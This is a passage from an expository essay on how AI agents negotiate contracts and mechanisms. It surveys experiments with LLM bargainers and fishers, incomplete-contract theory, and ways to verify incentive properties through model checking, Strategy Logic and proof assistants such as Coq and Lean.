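The prose contracts covered as many squares as the coded ones, about 2.6 per game. The agents needed four, so they still had to trade for the rest. They proposed 1.4 further deals per game under prose contracts and 3.0 under coded ones. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time under prose contracts and 74% under coded ones. They seem to have treated a vague agreement as if it already covered what they needed.

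On boards where only one agent depended on the other, coded contracts for squares raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger agent's. Contracts for points were often one-sided. On 39% of those boards, only one agent was to receive anything from the other. When the stronger agent made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it came out ahead by 7.4 points on average.

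Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about bargaining between agents of unequal ability. All but one model had one run per board and contract type.

### Rules that agents draft in prose

Agents had the most freedom in a fishing experiment by Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. Each month, a group of agents fished from a shared pond, whose stock grew back in proportion to what they left. They discussed rules in ordinary language and adopted them by majority vote. In one condition, a separate coding agent translated the agreement into a Python program, which the experiment ran and enforced. In another, the agreement stayed in prose and nobody enforced it.

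These agents could write almost any kind of rule instead of filling in a form. However, the instructions suggested catch limits, fines, payments, outside enforcement and temporary exclusion, so choosing one of these is not strong evidence of invention. Huang and colleagues also fixed the vote, the coding agent and the fishing game in advance. They did not measure how faithfully the programs matched the agreements, although they report that the translations seemed good.

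Unenforced agreements raised the total catch, but enforced ones did not. When the growth rate was fixed and known, the agents could have written the best possible rule, but they tended to set limits far below what the pond could sustain. Selfish agents used the pond at 65% efficiency under enforced contracts and 84% without any contract, although the fish lasted somewhat longer under the contracts. Agents renegotiated inefficient rules in only 12.2% of the rounds in which they could have improved them.

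Selfish agents also tried to exceed the catch limit in 28.2% of rounds under enforced contracts, where the program reduced their catch to the limit, and in 38.7% of rounds under unenforced ones.

### A language model that rewrites the rules for others

In other experiments, a separate language model changes the rules, and the players propose nothing. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, gave this role to a copy of Gemma 3, the small open model that also played the games. This designer could see each player's private information. It filled in four fields: a statement to all players, a separate statement to each of the two players, and the number of rounds in which they could exchange messages. It could not change payoffs, and nobody enforced its statements.

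They tested it on the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each prefers to stay on course while the other swerves, but the worst outcome is when both stay on course. The players talked sensibly about who should swerve and still failed to coordinate. After the researchers trained both the players and the designer, the players always reached an outcome where exactly one swerved, but they did not when the designer was untrained.

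In Chicken, statements alone can be enough to settle who swerves, because a driver who expects the other to stay on course does best by swerving. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more points whatever anyone says, so a designer who can't change the payoffs has to rely on players who want something besides their own points.

In a test on the prisoner's dilemma, Huh and Mohapatra told one player to aim for the equilibrium and the other to aim for an outcome that could not be improved for both. With training and a designer, the players learned to cooperate. Much the same happened without a designer when each player knew the other's objective, so the designer may have helped mainly by passing on information.

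### What a contract cannot distinguish

A contract can depend only on things that someone can observe and prove. Huang and colleagues argue that no realistic mechanism can therefore bring self-interested agents to the best total outcome in every situation. They build on the theory of incomplete contracts, which economists developed for agreements that cannot cover every contingency.

Their model has a finite number of possible states of the world, each with positive probability. The contract's language can distinguish only groups of states, so the same rule applies throughout a group. For a mechanism M, let W*(ω) be the highest total payoff available in state ω, and let W̄(M, ω) be the highest total in any equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under M. The expected loss is

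Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W̄(M, ω)].

The theorem is that Δ(M) is positive for every mechanism M the language allows. Δ(M) is at least pγ, where p is the probability of the least likely state and γ is the smallest loss from any outcome other than the best.

The proof also assumes that, under every permitted mechanism, there are some states in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. The conclusion follows almost directly from this premise, because the agents fall short in those states and so the average loss is positive. The important question is when the premise holds.

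Huang and colleagues prove that the premise holds in two kinds of social dilemma. In one, an agent can defect without leaving evidence, so the contract pays it the same whether it cooperates or not. In the other, the gain from defecting exceeds any reward or penalty the contract can impose. The premise fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcomes.

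Their experiments with hidden effort illustrate the case without evidence. Each player chooses whether to cooperate and also whether to work hard, but a contract can depend only on the choice to cooperate. If we apply their construction to the prisoner's dilemma above and multiply the payoffs by 12 to avoid fractions, a player earns the following once a contract has ensured that both cooperate:

| | Other works hard | Other slacks |
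|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 22 | 19 |
| Slacks | 24 | 18 |

If both players work hard, they earn 44 in total, but each could gain 2 by slacking. The contract cannot remove this incentive because its terms cannot depend on effort. In the best equilibrium, one player works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 43. As the theorem implies, some loss remains, but here it is only about 2%.

The proposed remedy is prosocial agents, who care about the group's total payoff W as well as their own payoff uᵢ. Such an agent maximises

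uᵢ + λW,

where λ measures how much weight it gives to the total. In the example, slacking gains a player 2 and lowers the total by 1, so both players work hard if λ is at least 2. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding this concern for others never destabilises an equilibrium that was already the best for the group.

In the experiments, selfish agents were told to maximise their own payoff and prosocial agents to maximise the group's. The table shows how often both players made the best choice for the group in prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort, averaged over five models.

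| | Selfish | No such instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced prose contract | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced code contract | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time under enforced contracts, but often slacked. When effort was not hidden, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under these contracts fell from 60 percentage points to 16 and was no longer statistically significant. This fits the theory, but the percentages count how often the players chose the single best combination, so a near miss such as 43 out of 44 counts as a failure. They therefore do not measure the unavoidable loss. Selfish agents' payoffs under enforced contracts were 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract. An ideal contract could have come much closer in games like our example, so much of that shortfall was probably avoidable.

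The success of the prosocial agents is not surprising either, since both players had instructions to choose what was best for the group. Among agents without such instructions, a contract that nobody enforced raised the success rate from 9% to 89%. However, the agents without a contract also could not talk to each other, so the conversation may have mattered more than the contract.

The theorem also does not rule out cleverer mechanisms. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties may not need to describe every state in advance if they can forecast their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, because a mechanism can use their later reports of what happened. With hidden effort, this could help only if each player can tell how hard the other worked. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists dispute whether parties can realistically commit not to renegotiate.

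Prosocial agents must know which action is best for the group in a state that the contract cannot identify, and the theory assumes that they all give the group's total the same weight. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can cause a group of prosocial ones to collapse. Of the five models they tested, only GPT-4o clearly took the group's interests into account without being told to. The researchers suggest that agents might inspect each other's source code before cooperating, which would mean checking the other participants as well as the rules.

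## What must a participant check, and how hard is it?

Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos (2008), in *Abstractions for Model-Checking Game-theoretic Properties of Auctions*, imagine a software agent that roams between online marketplaces. It arrives at one whose auction rules it has never seen, downloads them, and has to decide whether to take part and how to bid. An agent that receives a newly computed mechanism in the middle of a negotiation is in a similar position, but it may also be the first outsider ever to examine those rules. It has four things to find out:

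- What are the rules? The agent needs to know which outcome and payments follow from each combination of messages.
- Do the rules create the incentives that the proposer claims?
- Will whoever runs the mechanism follow the published rules?
- What do the other participants know and believe about the rules?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Ana can prove that truthful bidding is safe under the second-price rule and still overpay if the auctioneer invents a bid. An operator can also faithfully run rules that reward lying. No analysis of the published rules can guarantee that their designers will follow them.

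### Must everybody know that the rules work?

In *Realising Common Knowledge Assumptions in Agent Auctions* (2006), Guerin and Tadjouddine argued that many properties of an auction hold only if the game and its properties are common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on without end. In their example, truthful bidding is an equilibrium, but a bidder who doubts that the others know this may have good reason not to bid truthfully. Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos later applied the same requirement to strategyproof auctions.

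A bidder in a strategyproof auction needs less than this. Suppose Ben mistakes the sale of the painting for a first-price auction and bids 5, and Cleo bids at random. Their mistakes may change the price Ana faces, but she should still bid 10 because her own bid cannot change it. The other bidders' knowledge matters to someone who wants to predict the result, such as the seller, who would have earned 7 if Ben had understood the rules.

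The argument is much stronger for Bayesian mechanisms. Under the divorcing couple's Bayesian rules, the painting goes into joint ownership if both spouses report a low attachment, goes to the spouse who reports a high attachment if only one does, and is burned if both do. Let *h* be the probability that the wife reports high. A husband with a low attachment has an expected utility of 1 − *h* if he is honest and 2(1 − *h*) − 10*h* if he claims to be high, so honesty is at least as good for him only if *h* is at least 1/11.

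If the wife is always honest, *h* is 0.2 and the husband should be honest too. But if she cannot verify the rules, she may sometimes report low out of fear that the painting will burn. If he thinks a highly attached wife would report high less than about 45% of the time, *h* falls below 1/11 and he should lie.

Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. If the wife expects her husband to report high whatever his attachment, she should always report low, since she then gets 0 instead of −10. If he expects her always to report low, he should always report high. These strategies are an equilibrium of the same rules, and the husband always gets the painting. The couple's expected total is then 21.6 instead of 32.48, no better than under a rule that ignores their reports. Both spouses could understand the rules perfectly and still end up there, so they also have to expect honesty from each other.

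For this, however, it is enough for the husband to believe that a highly attached wife would be honest at least 45% of the time. He does not need an endless chain of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge, for when strict common knowledge seems impossible. How weak the belief can be depends on the mechanism. Under the Bayesian bridge mechanism, East was already indifferent and had no room for a weaker belief.

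### How much work is a direct check?

If the rules are a finite table, a participant can check strategyproofness by comparing the truthful report with every alternative. The linear program needed up to nTⁿ⁺¹ such comparisons for *n* participants with *T* types each. The following figures are for eight types per participant and a computer that makes a billion comparisons a second.

| Participants | Rows in the table | Comparisons | Time |
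|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 12,288 | 0.00001 seconds |
| 5 | 32,768 | 1.3 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 5,800 years |

Golowich and Li (2021) point out in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that this check takes time proportional to the size of the payoff table. The check is therefore easy for anyone who can store and read the table, but the table soon becomes too large for that.

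A participant who cares only about its own report has much less to check. It knows its own type, so it only has to compare reporting that type truthfully with its alternatives, which takes about one comparison per row. With three participants, that means 512 comparisons instead of 12,288. With twenty participants, the check would still take more than 36 years.

This shortcut is not enough for a Bayesian mechanism, because a participant must also know that the others have reason to be truthful. With ten participants and eight possible types each, there are only 640 Bayesian conditions, but each one averages over the 134 million combinations of types that the other nine could have.

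In practice, the proposer would send a formula or program that computes each row when needed, rather than a table with a billion rows. Golowich and Li studied rules and payoffs written as Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and proved that checking strategyproofness is then co-NP-complete. If the rules fail, one combination of types and one lie that benefits the participant who tells it are enough to prove it. But no known method quickly finds such an example, or establishes that there is none, in every case.

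Rules can be hard to check because they can contain a hidden exception. Suppose a bidder can normally buy an item for 5, and 100 other participants each report "true" or "false". If those reports satisfy a long logical formula, the bidder instead gets the item for whatever value they report, and so should report as little as possible. The rules are strategyproof only if no combination of the 100 reports satisfies the formula, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

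A proposer with a stake in the result could take advantage of this. The proposer can easily build a complicated formula around a solution they have already chosen, and that solution can be very hard for others to find. The proposer would then know when the exception applies, while the others would see only rules that worked in every case they tried. Participants who cannot read the rules at all are no better off. Even if each of n participants can make only two possible bids, finding a single hidden violation can take on the order of 2ⁿ trials, according to *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026).

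### Why no program can check all rules

Rules written as unrestricted programs raise a harder problem. In *Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms*, Pauly (2018) created a language for mechanisms by taking a simple programming language with loops and adding one instruction, which lets a group of participants choose values at the same time. This is enough to write auctions, voting procedures and negotiations. In one of Pauly's examples, two people take turns proposing a price for a car until one of them agrees or gives up, so the negotiation may never end.

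No program can check everything that such a language can express. To see this, take any program P and use it in a rule for selling an item to one buyer, who may report any whole number *r*:

1. The seller runs P for *r* steps.
2. If P has stopped by then, the buyer gets the item free.
3. Otherwise, the buyer gets the item for 5 if *r* is at least 5, and gets nothing if it is lower.

If P never stops, the rule is a fixed price of 5, and the buyer has no reason to lie. If P stops after a million steps, a buyer who values the item at 20 should report a million and get it for free. A program that could check every rule of this kind could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

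The seller's rule always finishes, so requiring every procedure to finish would not remove the difficulty. Limiting both the possible reports and the running time would remove it, because a participant could then run the rules on every combination of reports. However, this again takes an exponential amount of work.

Guerin and Tadjouddine concluded that an agent cannot feasibly determine the properties of an arbitrary set of rules. They saw two solutions, which designers can combine. One is to give the agent information about the properties, for instance by publishing a proof with the rules. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) likewise accepts that finding a proof may take human research, since whether an incentive property holds may be undecidable.

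The other solution is to restrict the form of the rules. In *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, Brânzei and Procaccia (2014) ask why an agent would believe that a mechanism is truthful. For the problem of where to put a public facility on a line, they allow only decision trees that compare the participants' reported locations. A program can check whether such a tree is truthful in time polynomial in the tree's size and the number of participants.

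### A machine check of the second-price auction

Software can check particular rules even without a checker that works for all rules. A model checker is a program that explores the states a system can reach and tests whether some property holds in them. Tadjouddine and colleagues used a model checker called Spin to compare a bidder's payoff from a truthful bid with the payoff from any other bid in a second-price (Vickrey) auction. Bids could range from 0 to 1,000, and the computer had 2 gigabytes of memory.

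| Bidders | Memory (MB) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 146.72 | 1.20 |
| 300 | 795.92 | 6.44 |
| 500 | 904.20 | 7.20 |
| 600 | 1,083.30 | 8.29 |
| 700 | ran out | – |

Tadjouddine and colleagues describe the run with 600 bidders as a check of the full space of possibilities. If that means Spin checked every combination of bids, it cannot be right, because there are 1,001⁶⁰⁰ combinations, a number with about 1,800 digits, and no computer could go through them in eight seconds.

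This is probably because they used Spin's bitstate option, which saves memory by marking each visited state with a few bits instead of storing the whole state. Two different states can have the same bits, in which case Spin skips the later one without exploring it. Any violation it reports is real, but it may miss others. An exhaustive search would have run out of memory or time with far fewer bidders.

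### Replacing numbers with three cases

The researchers avoided this limit with an abstraction, which replaces many concrete cases with a few general ones. For a bidder with value *v*, every other bid is above, equal to or below *v*. The other bids can include any one, any two or all three of these kinds, which makes seven combinations. The bidder's own bid can also be above, equal to or below *v*, so there are 3 × 7 = 21 cases, however many bidders there are and however high they can bid.

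We can go through these cases by hand for Ana, who values the painting at 10. Only the highest rival bid affects her, so the seven combinations reduce to three.

| Ana's bid | Highest rival bid is below 10 | Highest rival bid is 10 | Highest rival bid is above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | wins and gains | gains 0 | gains 0 |
| Above 10 | wins and gains the same | gains 0 | gains 0, or wins at a loss |
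| Below 10 | gains the same, or loses the auction and gains 0 | gains 0 | gains 0 |

In every column, the truthful bid in the top row does at least as well as the others.

A model checker needs arithmetic for such cases too. If it records only that two amounts are below 10, it cannot determine whether subtracting one from the other gives another amount below 10, as in 7 − 4, or a negative one, as in 4 − 7, so it has to check both possibilities.

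With this abstraction, Spin checked the auction for any number of bidders in 0.31 seconds, using 3.65 megabytes of memory. The researchers also used program slicing, which removes the parts of a program that do not affect the property being checked. For example, Spin can check Ana's incentives without computing Ben's payoff. Slicing reduced these figures to 0.25 seconds and 3.02 megabytes.

The abstract auction includes everything that can happen in the real one, and possibly more, so if lying is never profitable in the abstract version, it is never profitable in the real auction. But if Spin finds a profitable lie, it may depend on a combination of events that the real auction does not allow. Someone then has to work out whether the lie would also be profitable in the real auction, or refine the abstraction.

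People also had to choose the three kinds of bid, rewrite the arithmetic and prove by hand that the abstraction was sound, meaning that if the abstract version passes the check, the real one does too. Tadjouddine and colleagues acknowledge that this takes creativity, and they suggest publishing the abstraction with the mechanism so that agents can run the check automatically.

An agent would then also need a reason to trust the abstraction. A careless abstraction might treat all payoffs between 0 and 10 as equal. In a first-price auction where the best rival bid is 7, Ana, who values the item at 10, gains 0 by bidding 10 and 2 by bidding 8. An agent using this abstraction would miss the difference and could wrongly conclude that the auction is strategyproof.

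The method also succeeded largely because the second-price rule is simple. The rule depends only on how bids compare, and its proof has been known since 1961. Brânzei and Procaccia object that model checking must rely on heuristics because the general problem is so hard. With *m* items, the abstraction leaves 21ᵐ cases, about 4 million for five items and 17 trillion for ten. *Abstracting and verifying strategy-proofness for auction mechanisms* (Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos, 2009) extended the method to a combinatorial auction, but only a tractable one. The 512-entry table for selling two items to three bidders may have no comparable pattern for an abstraction to use.

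### Languages for describing auctions

An agent can only analyse rules that it can read. In the doctoral thesis *Logiques pour la Représentation et la Conception d'Enchères*, Mittelmann (2022) observes that bidding software usually works in just one kind of market, and proposes the Auction Description Language, in which a designer writes the rules as logical statements. It builds on the Game Description Language, which is used to describe rules to programs that play unfamiliar games. Mittelmann used the new language to describe many kinds of auction, including a simultaneous ascending auction and an exchange that uses the VCG mechanism.

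Such a language removes much of the ambiguity in the prose contracts about coloured squares, which a judge had to interpret. A formal rule fixes the answer in advance, but the agents still have to check that it matches what they intended.

The basic language describes what bidders may do and the results of their actions, but it cannot express whether a bidding strategy is good. Mittelmann extended it to represent bidders' knowledge and their limited ability to reason about each other. Researchers have mostly used Strategy Logic for statements about equilibria and strategyproofness.

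### Putting incentives into logic

Strategy Logic has variables that stand for strategies, as algebra has variables that stand for numbers. It can therefore express that a participant has a strategy with a certain property, or that every strategy has that property. Alternating-time Temporal Logic, an earlier language, could express what a group of participants can bring about, but not their preferences or an equilibrium between them.

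Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design*, added numerical payoffs and knowledge to Strategy Logic. Let Vᵢ be participant *i*'s payoff when the mechanism ends. In simplified notation, the strategy sᵢ is dominant for *i* if

Vᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(sᵢ, t₋ᵢ) for all tᵢ and t₋ᵢ,

where tᵢ is any other strategy for *i* and t₋ᵢ is any combination of strategies for the others. Strategyproofness means that truthful reporting meets this condition, and the logic can express equilibrium, individual rationality, efficiency and balanced payments in a similar way.

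The same formulas apply to mechanisms with several rounds. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it, say from 1 in steps of one third. A bidder's strategy specifies whether to accept or wait at each price. It must prescribe the same action in any two situations that the bidder cannot tell apart. Ana can plan to accept at 2/3, but she cannot plan to accept just before Ben would, because she does not know his value.

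Formulas can also refer to what bidders know. Maubert and colleagues give the example of a revenue target from Jing Chen and Silvio Micali. For each bidder, we find the largest amount that the bidder is sure somebody, possibly themselves, would be willing to pay. The target is the second-largest of these amounts. Suppose Ben knows that Ana values the painting at 9 or more, while Ana and Cleo know only their own values. The amounts are 10 for Ana, 9 for Ben and 4 for Cleo, so the target is 9. A second-price auction would earn only 7. Chen and Micali designed an auction whose equilibrium revenue comes as close to the target as the designer likes, so what the bidders know about each other affects what the seller can earn.

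### What the logical check costs

Maubert and colleagues proved that checking a formula of their logic is PSPACE-complete if each strategy depends only on the current situation and the payoff functions are not too hard to compute. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. A checker can reuse the same memory as it tries each strategy in turn, but this may take exponential time.

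The input can also be enormous. The model of a mechanism has a separate starting point for every combination of types, so ten participants with eight types each need more than a billion starting points. The logic lets us state many properties precisely and check them with the same algorithm, but it does not avoid the growth that makes tables unmanageable. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (2025), which studies auctions that spread through a network as participants bring in others, reports the same complexity for one of its logics.

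Bayesian mechanisms are harder still to check. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2022) uses a probabilistic version of Strategy Logic, which can also describe mechanisms that use lotteries. One example is an auction in which bidders may buy immediately at a high price. If nobody does, the seller picks one of the highest bidders at random. Another is the dAGVA mechanism, which satisfies the logic's condition for Bayesian incentive compatibility but not its condition for individual rationality.

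In this logic, the best known upper bound on the memory needed for checking is exponential in the size of the mechanism's model and triply exponential in the size of the formula. If strategies may depend on everything that has happened so far, no algorithm can check every case. The method also assumes that the distribution of types is publicly known. A successful check therefore shows that honesty is an equilibrium under that distribution, but not that the distribution is correct or that the participants believe it.

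Agents that change their rules during an interaction also need to know how a proposed amendment would affect properties they have already checked. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) describes a logic that can express whether a mechanism has a property now and whether it would still have it after a given sequence of changes. An agent could check this before voting on an amendment, and the paper suggests that a program could also search for changes that would produce a desired property.

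### Generating rules from a list of requirements

If a designer can state requirements in logic, a program may be able to construct rules that meet them. *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2022) proposed this as an alternative to optimisation. The designer can specify some of the rules and leave the rest open. This allows mechanisms with several rounds, which the linear program for direct mechanisms does not produce.

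Their example is a Japanese auction, where the price rises until only one bidder remains. The designer requires, among other things, that:

- the price starts at 0 and rises by a fixed step while the item is unsold and the price is below its limit;
- the last remaining bidder wins and pays the current price, and the others pay nothing;
- for every combination of types, some equilibrium is efficient and leaves nobody worse off for having joined.

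Formulas in this logic have numerical values, which can express how well a mechanism meets the requirements. Once the designer fixes the numbers that may appear in the mechanism, only finitely many values are possible. The algorithm tries these values from highest to lowest until it finds a mechanism that reaches one. It can therefore still look for the best available compromise when an impossibility theorem rules out a perfect solution.

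The general problem is undecidable, but Mittelmann and colleagues solved it in two cases. In one, the designer fixes a finite set of actions in advance, such as "accept" and "decline" in the Japanese auction. In the other, participants take turns, as in the researchers' version of an English auction with two bidders.

Even then, the limit on the running time is triply exponential in the size of the requirements when these include an equilibrium condition. A triply exponential function such as 2 to the power 2 to the power 2ᵏ is about 10⁷⁷ when *k* is 3. Mittelmann and colleagues say that the list of requirements is usually short, but the equilibrium condition in their Japanese auction has a separate part for every combination of types, so with three bidders and eight types each it would have 512 parts. They prove that a suitable mechanism exists and that their algorithm would produce it,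 but they do not report running the algorithm.

A participant who receives the generated rules must still check what the requirements guarantee. In the Japanese auction, they ensure at least one good equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria, as there were for the divorcing couple. The participants then need some way to know which equilibrium to expect.

The generated rules may also be hard to check with the same tools. The algorithm assumes that participants can base each move on everything that has happened so far, but the PSPACE result covers strategies that depend only on the current situation. *Formal verification and synthesis of mechanisms for social choice* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2024) combines checking and generation in one framework. A participant who did not run the generating program must still repeat its work, check the result separately or trust whoever ran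 it.

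## Can the designer supply a checkable proof?

A designer who knows why a set of rules works can write a proof that spares the participants most of the search needed to check it. Suppose 101 other participants each report "true" or "false", and a bidder can buy an item for 5 unless the two reports are equally common, in which case the bidder pays whatever value they reported. A program that tried every combination of the others' reports would have to check 2¹⁰¹ cases. The designer only has to point out that 101 is odd, so the two groups can't be the same size and the exception never applies.

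Finding such an argument may take years of research, but checking it is routine if every step is explicit. Programs called proof assistants do the checking, and widely used ones include Coq (now Rocq), Lean and Isabelle. Someone writes the definitions, the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the claim only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* points out that the designer has to construct a proof only once, and every participant can then check it automatically without understanding it.

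Checking strategyproofness is co-NP-complete for rules written as circuits. So unless NP and co-NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt, some strategyproof rules have no short proof. But the designer chooses the rules, so it can avoid those it has no proof for.

### Auctions that carry their own proofs

In 1997, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code for computers that receive programs from strangers. The sender attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the receiver checks it before running anything. Bai, Tadjouddine and colleagues (2013), in *A Proof-Carrying Code Approach to Certificate Auction Mechanisms*, applied this idea to a software agent that arrives at an unfamiliar auction house:

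1. The auctioneer writes the rules in Coq, including how to find the winner and each bidder's payoff.
2. The auctioneer states a property in the same language, for example that no bid earns more than a truthful one.
3. The auctioneer constructs a proof, with human help, and publishes it with the rules.
4. The agent downloads all this and runs a standalone checker on it.
5. If the checker accepts the proof, the agent decides whether to join and how to bid. If not, it has no reason to believe the claim.

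Bai and colleagues did this for two auctions, the second-price (Vickrey) auction and the English auction, in which bidders openly outbid each other. For the second-price auction, they compared a truthful bid with higher and lower bids in six cases. The truthful bid did better in two and equally well in the other four. They do not report how long a check takes.

If an auctioneer attached the Vickrey proof to a first-price auction, the checker would reject the proof because it does not fit the rules. Bai and colleagues conclude that the agent then knows the auction is not strategyproof. A first-price auction is indeed not strategyproof, but the rejection does not establish this, because a strategyproof auction with a faulty proof would also fail the check.

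An accepted proof can also establish less than its description suggests. The payoff formula in the Vickrey proof takes the second-highest bid as a given number. Suppose Ben, who values the painting at 7, bids 8 against Ana's 10. He loses and gets 0, but the second-highest bid is his own 8, so the formula gives him 7 − 8 = −1. The proof is sound only if we read that number as the highest rival bid. The English auction proof compares bidding above one's value with stopping at or below it. It does not show that a bidder should stay in until the price reaches their value, because it leaves out what a bidder can lose by quitting too early.

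In this procedure, the agent gets the checker from the auctioneer, so a dishonest auctioneer could supply one that accepts everything. An agent should get its checker from an independent source before it meets any auctioneer.

To recognise an auction, the agent must also already know its formal description. *Enabling Automatic Certification of Online Auctions* (2014) addresses this problem by translating auction descriptions from a standard web language into Coq.

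### Proving a complex Bayesian mechanism truthful

In *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design*, Gilles Barthe and colleagues took on a much harder case, a mechanism that Jason Hartline, Robert Kleinberg and Azarakhsh Malekian published in 2011. It turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism.

To see how it works, suppose a participant values an item at 10 or 4 with equal probability. An algorithm gives the item with probability 0.5 to someone who reports 10 and with probability 0.75 to someone who reports 4. No payments can make this algorithm truthful by itself, because a participant with the higher value would have to receive the item at least as often. The mechanism therefore changes what the algorithm sees. If the participant reports 10, it might proceed as follows:

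1. It draws an imaginary competitor, called a replica, from the prior. Say the replica's value is 4.
2. It draws two substitute reports, called surrogates, from the prior. Say they are 10 and 4.
3. It works out what each surrogate is worth. Surrogate 4 brings a 75% chance of the item, which is worth 7.5 to the participant and 3 to the replica. Surrogate 10 is worth 5 to the participant and 2 to the replica.
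4. It uses the VCG mechanism to assign the surrogates. The participant gets surrogate 4, because 7.5 + 2 is more than 5 + 3, and pays 1 for the replica's loss.
5. It runs the algorithm on the surrogate instead of the participant's own report.

The participant's expected payoff is 7.5 − 1 = 6.5. If they had claimed a value of 4, they would have received either surrogate 4 for a payment of 1, with a payoff of 6.5, or surrogate 10 for nothing, with a payoff of 5, so lying would not have helped.

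With several participants, the mechanism does this for each of them separately. Every surrogate has the same distribution as a true type, so the calculation of a surrogate's value remains correct for everyone else.

Barthe and colleagues wrote a participant's payoff as a program and compared two runs of it. The participant has the same true type in both runs, but reports it truthfully in one and may report anything in the other. The researchers added notes to the program stating what should hold at each point, including that the expected payoff is never lower in the truthful run. Automatic solvers then proved all but three of the resulting conditions.

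The researchers proved two of these by hand in Coq and described them as uninteresting. The third was that surrogates have the same distribution as true types. To prove it, they rewrote the program in small steps that left its results unchanged, until it became a simple draw from the prior. The solvers also verified that the VCG mechanism is truthful, without such manual work.

The proof covers any algorithm and any number of participants, so a designer could use a newly computed algorithm without writing another proof. But it assumes that the mechanism knows the prior and can calculate the averages exactly, and a participant still has to believe that the others will be truthful. Publishing the proof supports that belief, since everyone can check that the others have reason to be truthful.

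### Libraries of verified mechanisms

Emilio Gallego Arias, who worked on that project, later criticised its tools. In *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design*, Jouvelot and Gallego Arias (2022) object that the solvers do not produce proofs that a small kernel can check. The tools also take many mathematical facts as axioms, and if two axioms contradict each other, a user can prove anything.

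Their own library, mech.v, is almost 6,000 lines of Coq. It covers seven kinds of auction and gives counterexamples for those that are not truthful, such as the first-price auction. For the general VCG mechanism, it proves that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, that no truthful participant loses by joining, and that the mechanism never pays participants.

The library also shows how to reuse a proof. Search engines can sell advertising slots with a version of VCG that has a faster price formula. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo value a click at 10, 7 and 4, and two slots receive a click with probability 0.5 and 0.2. Ana gets the better slot, and the fast formula charges her

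7 × (0.5 − 0.2) + 4 × 0.2 = 2.9.

The general VCG rule gives the same price. Ben and Cleo would get 3.5 and 0.8 without Ana, and they get 1.4 and 0 with her, a combined loss of 2.9. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias proved that bids, outcomes and payoffs in the two versions always correspond, so the general proof of truthfulness also covers the fast version. Both proofs assume only one outcome has the highest total value, so they do not cover ties.

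Coq's kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and Jouvelot and Gallego Arias warn that it is not designed to withstand deliberate attacks. This matters little to a mathematician checking honest work, but a proposer with a stake in the outcome might look for a bug that lets a false proof through. Running several independent checkers makes such a bug harder to exploit.

Researchers have also worked on the software that runs an auction. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) uses Isabelle to generate a working program directly from a verified description. According to Barthe and colleagues, a 2015 continuation of this work proved properties such as that prices are never negative, but it proved nothing about incentives.

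### Proofs written by language models

Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing formal proofs. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes Vickrey's theorem, by then 55 years old, as the basic test case for auctions. Language models have since greatly reduced this labour.

Two separate projects, both called EconCSLib, use AI tools to build Lean libraries for economics. In *EconCSLib*, Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had experts choose the definitions and used AI mainly to help with the proofs. Their library has over 40,000 lines and 1,300 theorems, with no added axioms, and covers the Vickrey auction, VCG mechanisms and Myerson's optimal auction. They found AI tools very effective at routine proofs, but people still had to check that the formal statements captured the intended economic model.

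Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, went further and had a language model translate whole research papers into Lean. By July 2026, the model had fully formalised 20 papers and part of four more, including studies of auctions for digital goods and search advertising. The translations total 986,391 lines, none of which Garg wrote. At standard prices, the computation for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost about $16,000, or roughly $900 a paper.

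Lean checks the proofs, but not whether the model translated a paper's claims correctly. Formalizing the search-advertising paper took 133,338 lines, but a reader who trusts Lean needs to check only 26 statements and the definitions they use. By my count of Garg's figures, people had reviewed only 10 of the 704 statements in the 20 finished papers.

Garg mostly relies on language models for this check too. One translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the translation with the original. Since these models may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the Lean code, a participant with much at stake would want a more independent check. One common error was to assume something the paper set out to prove.

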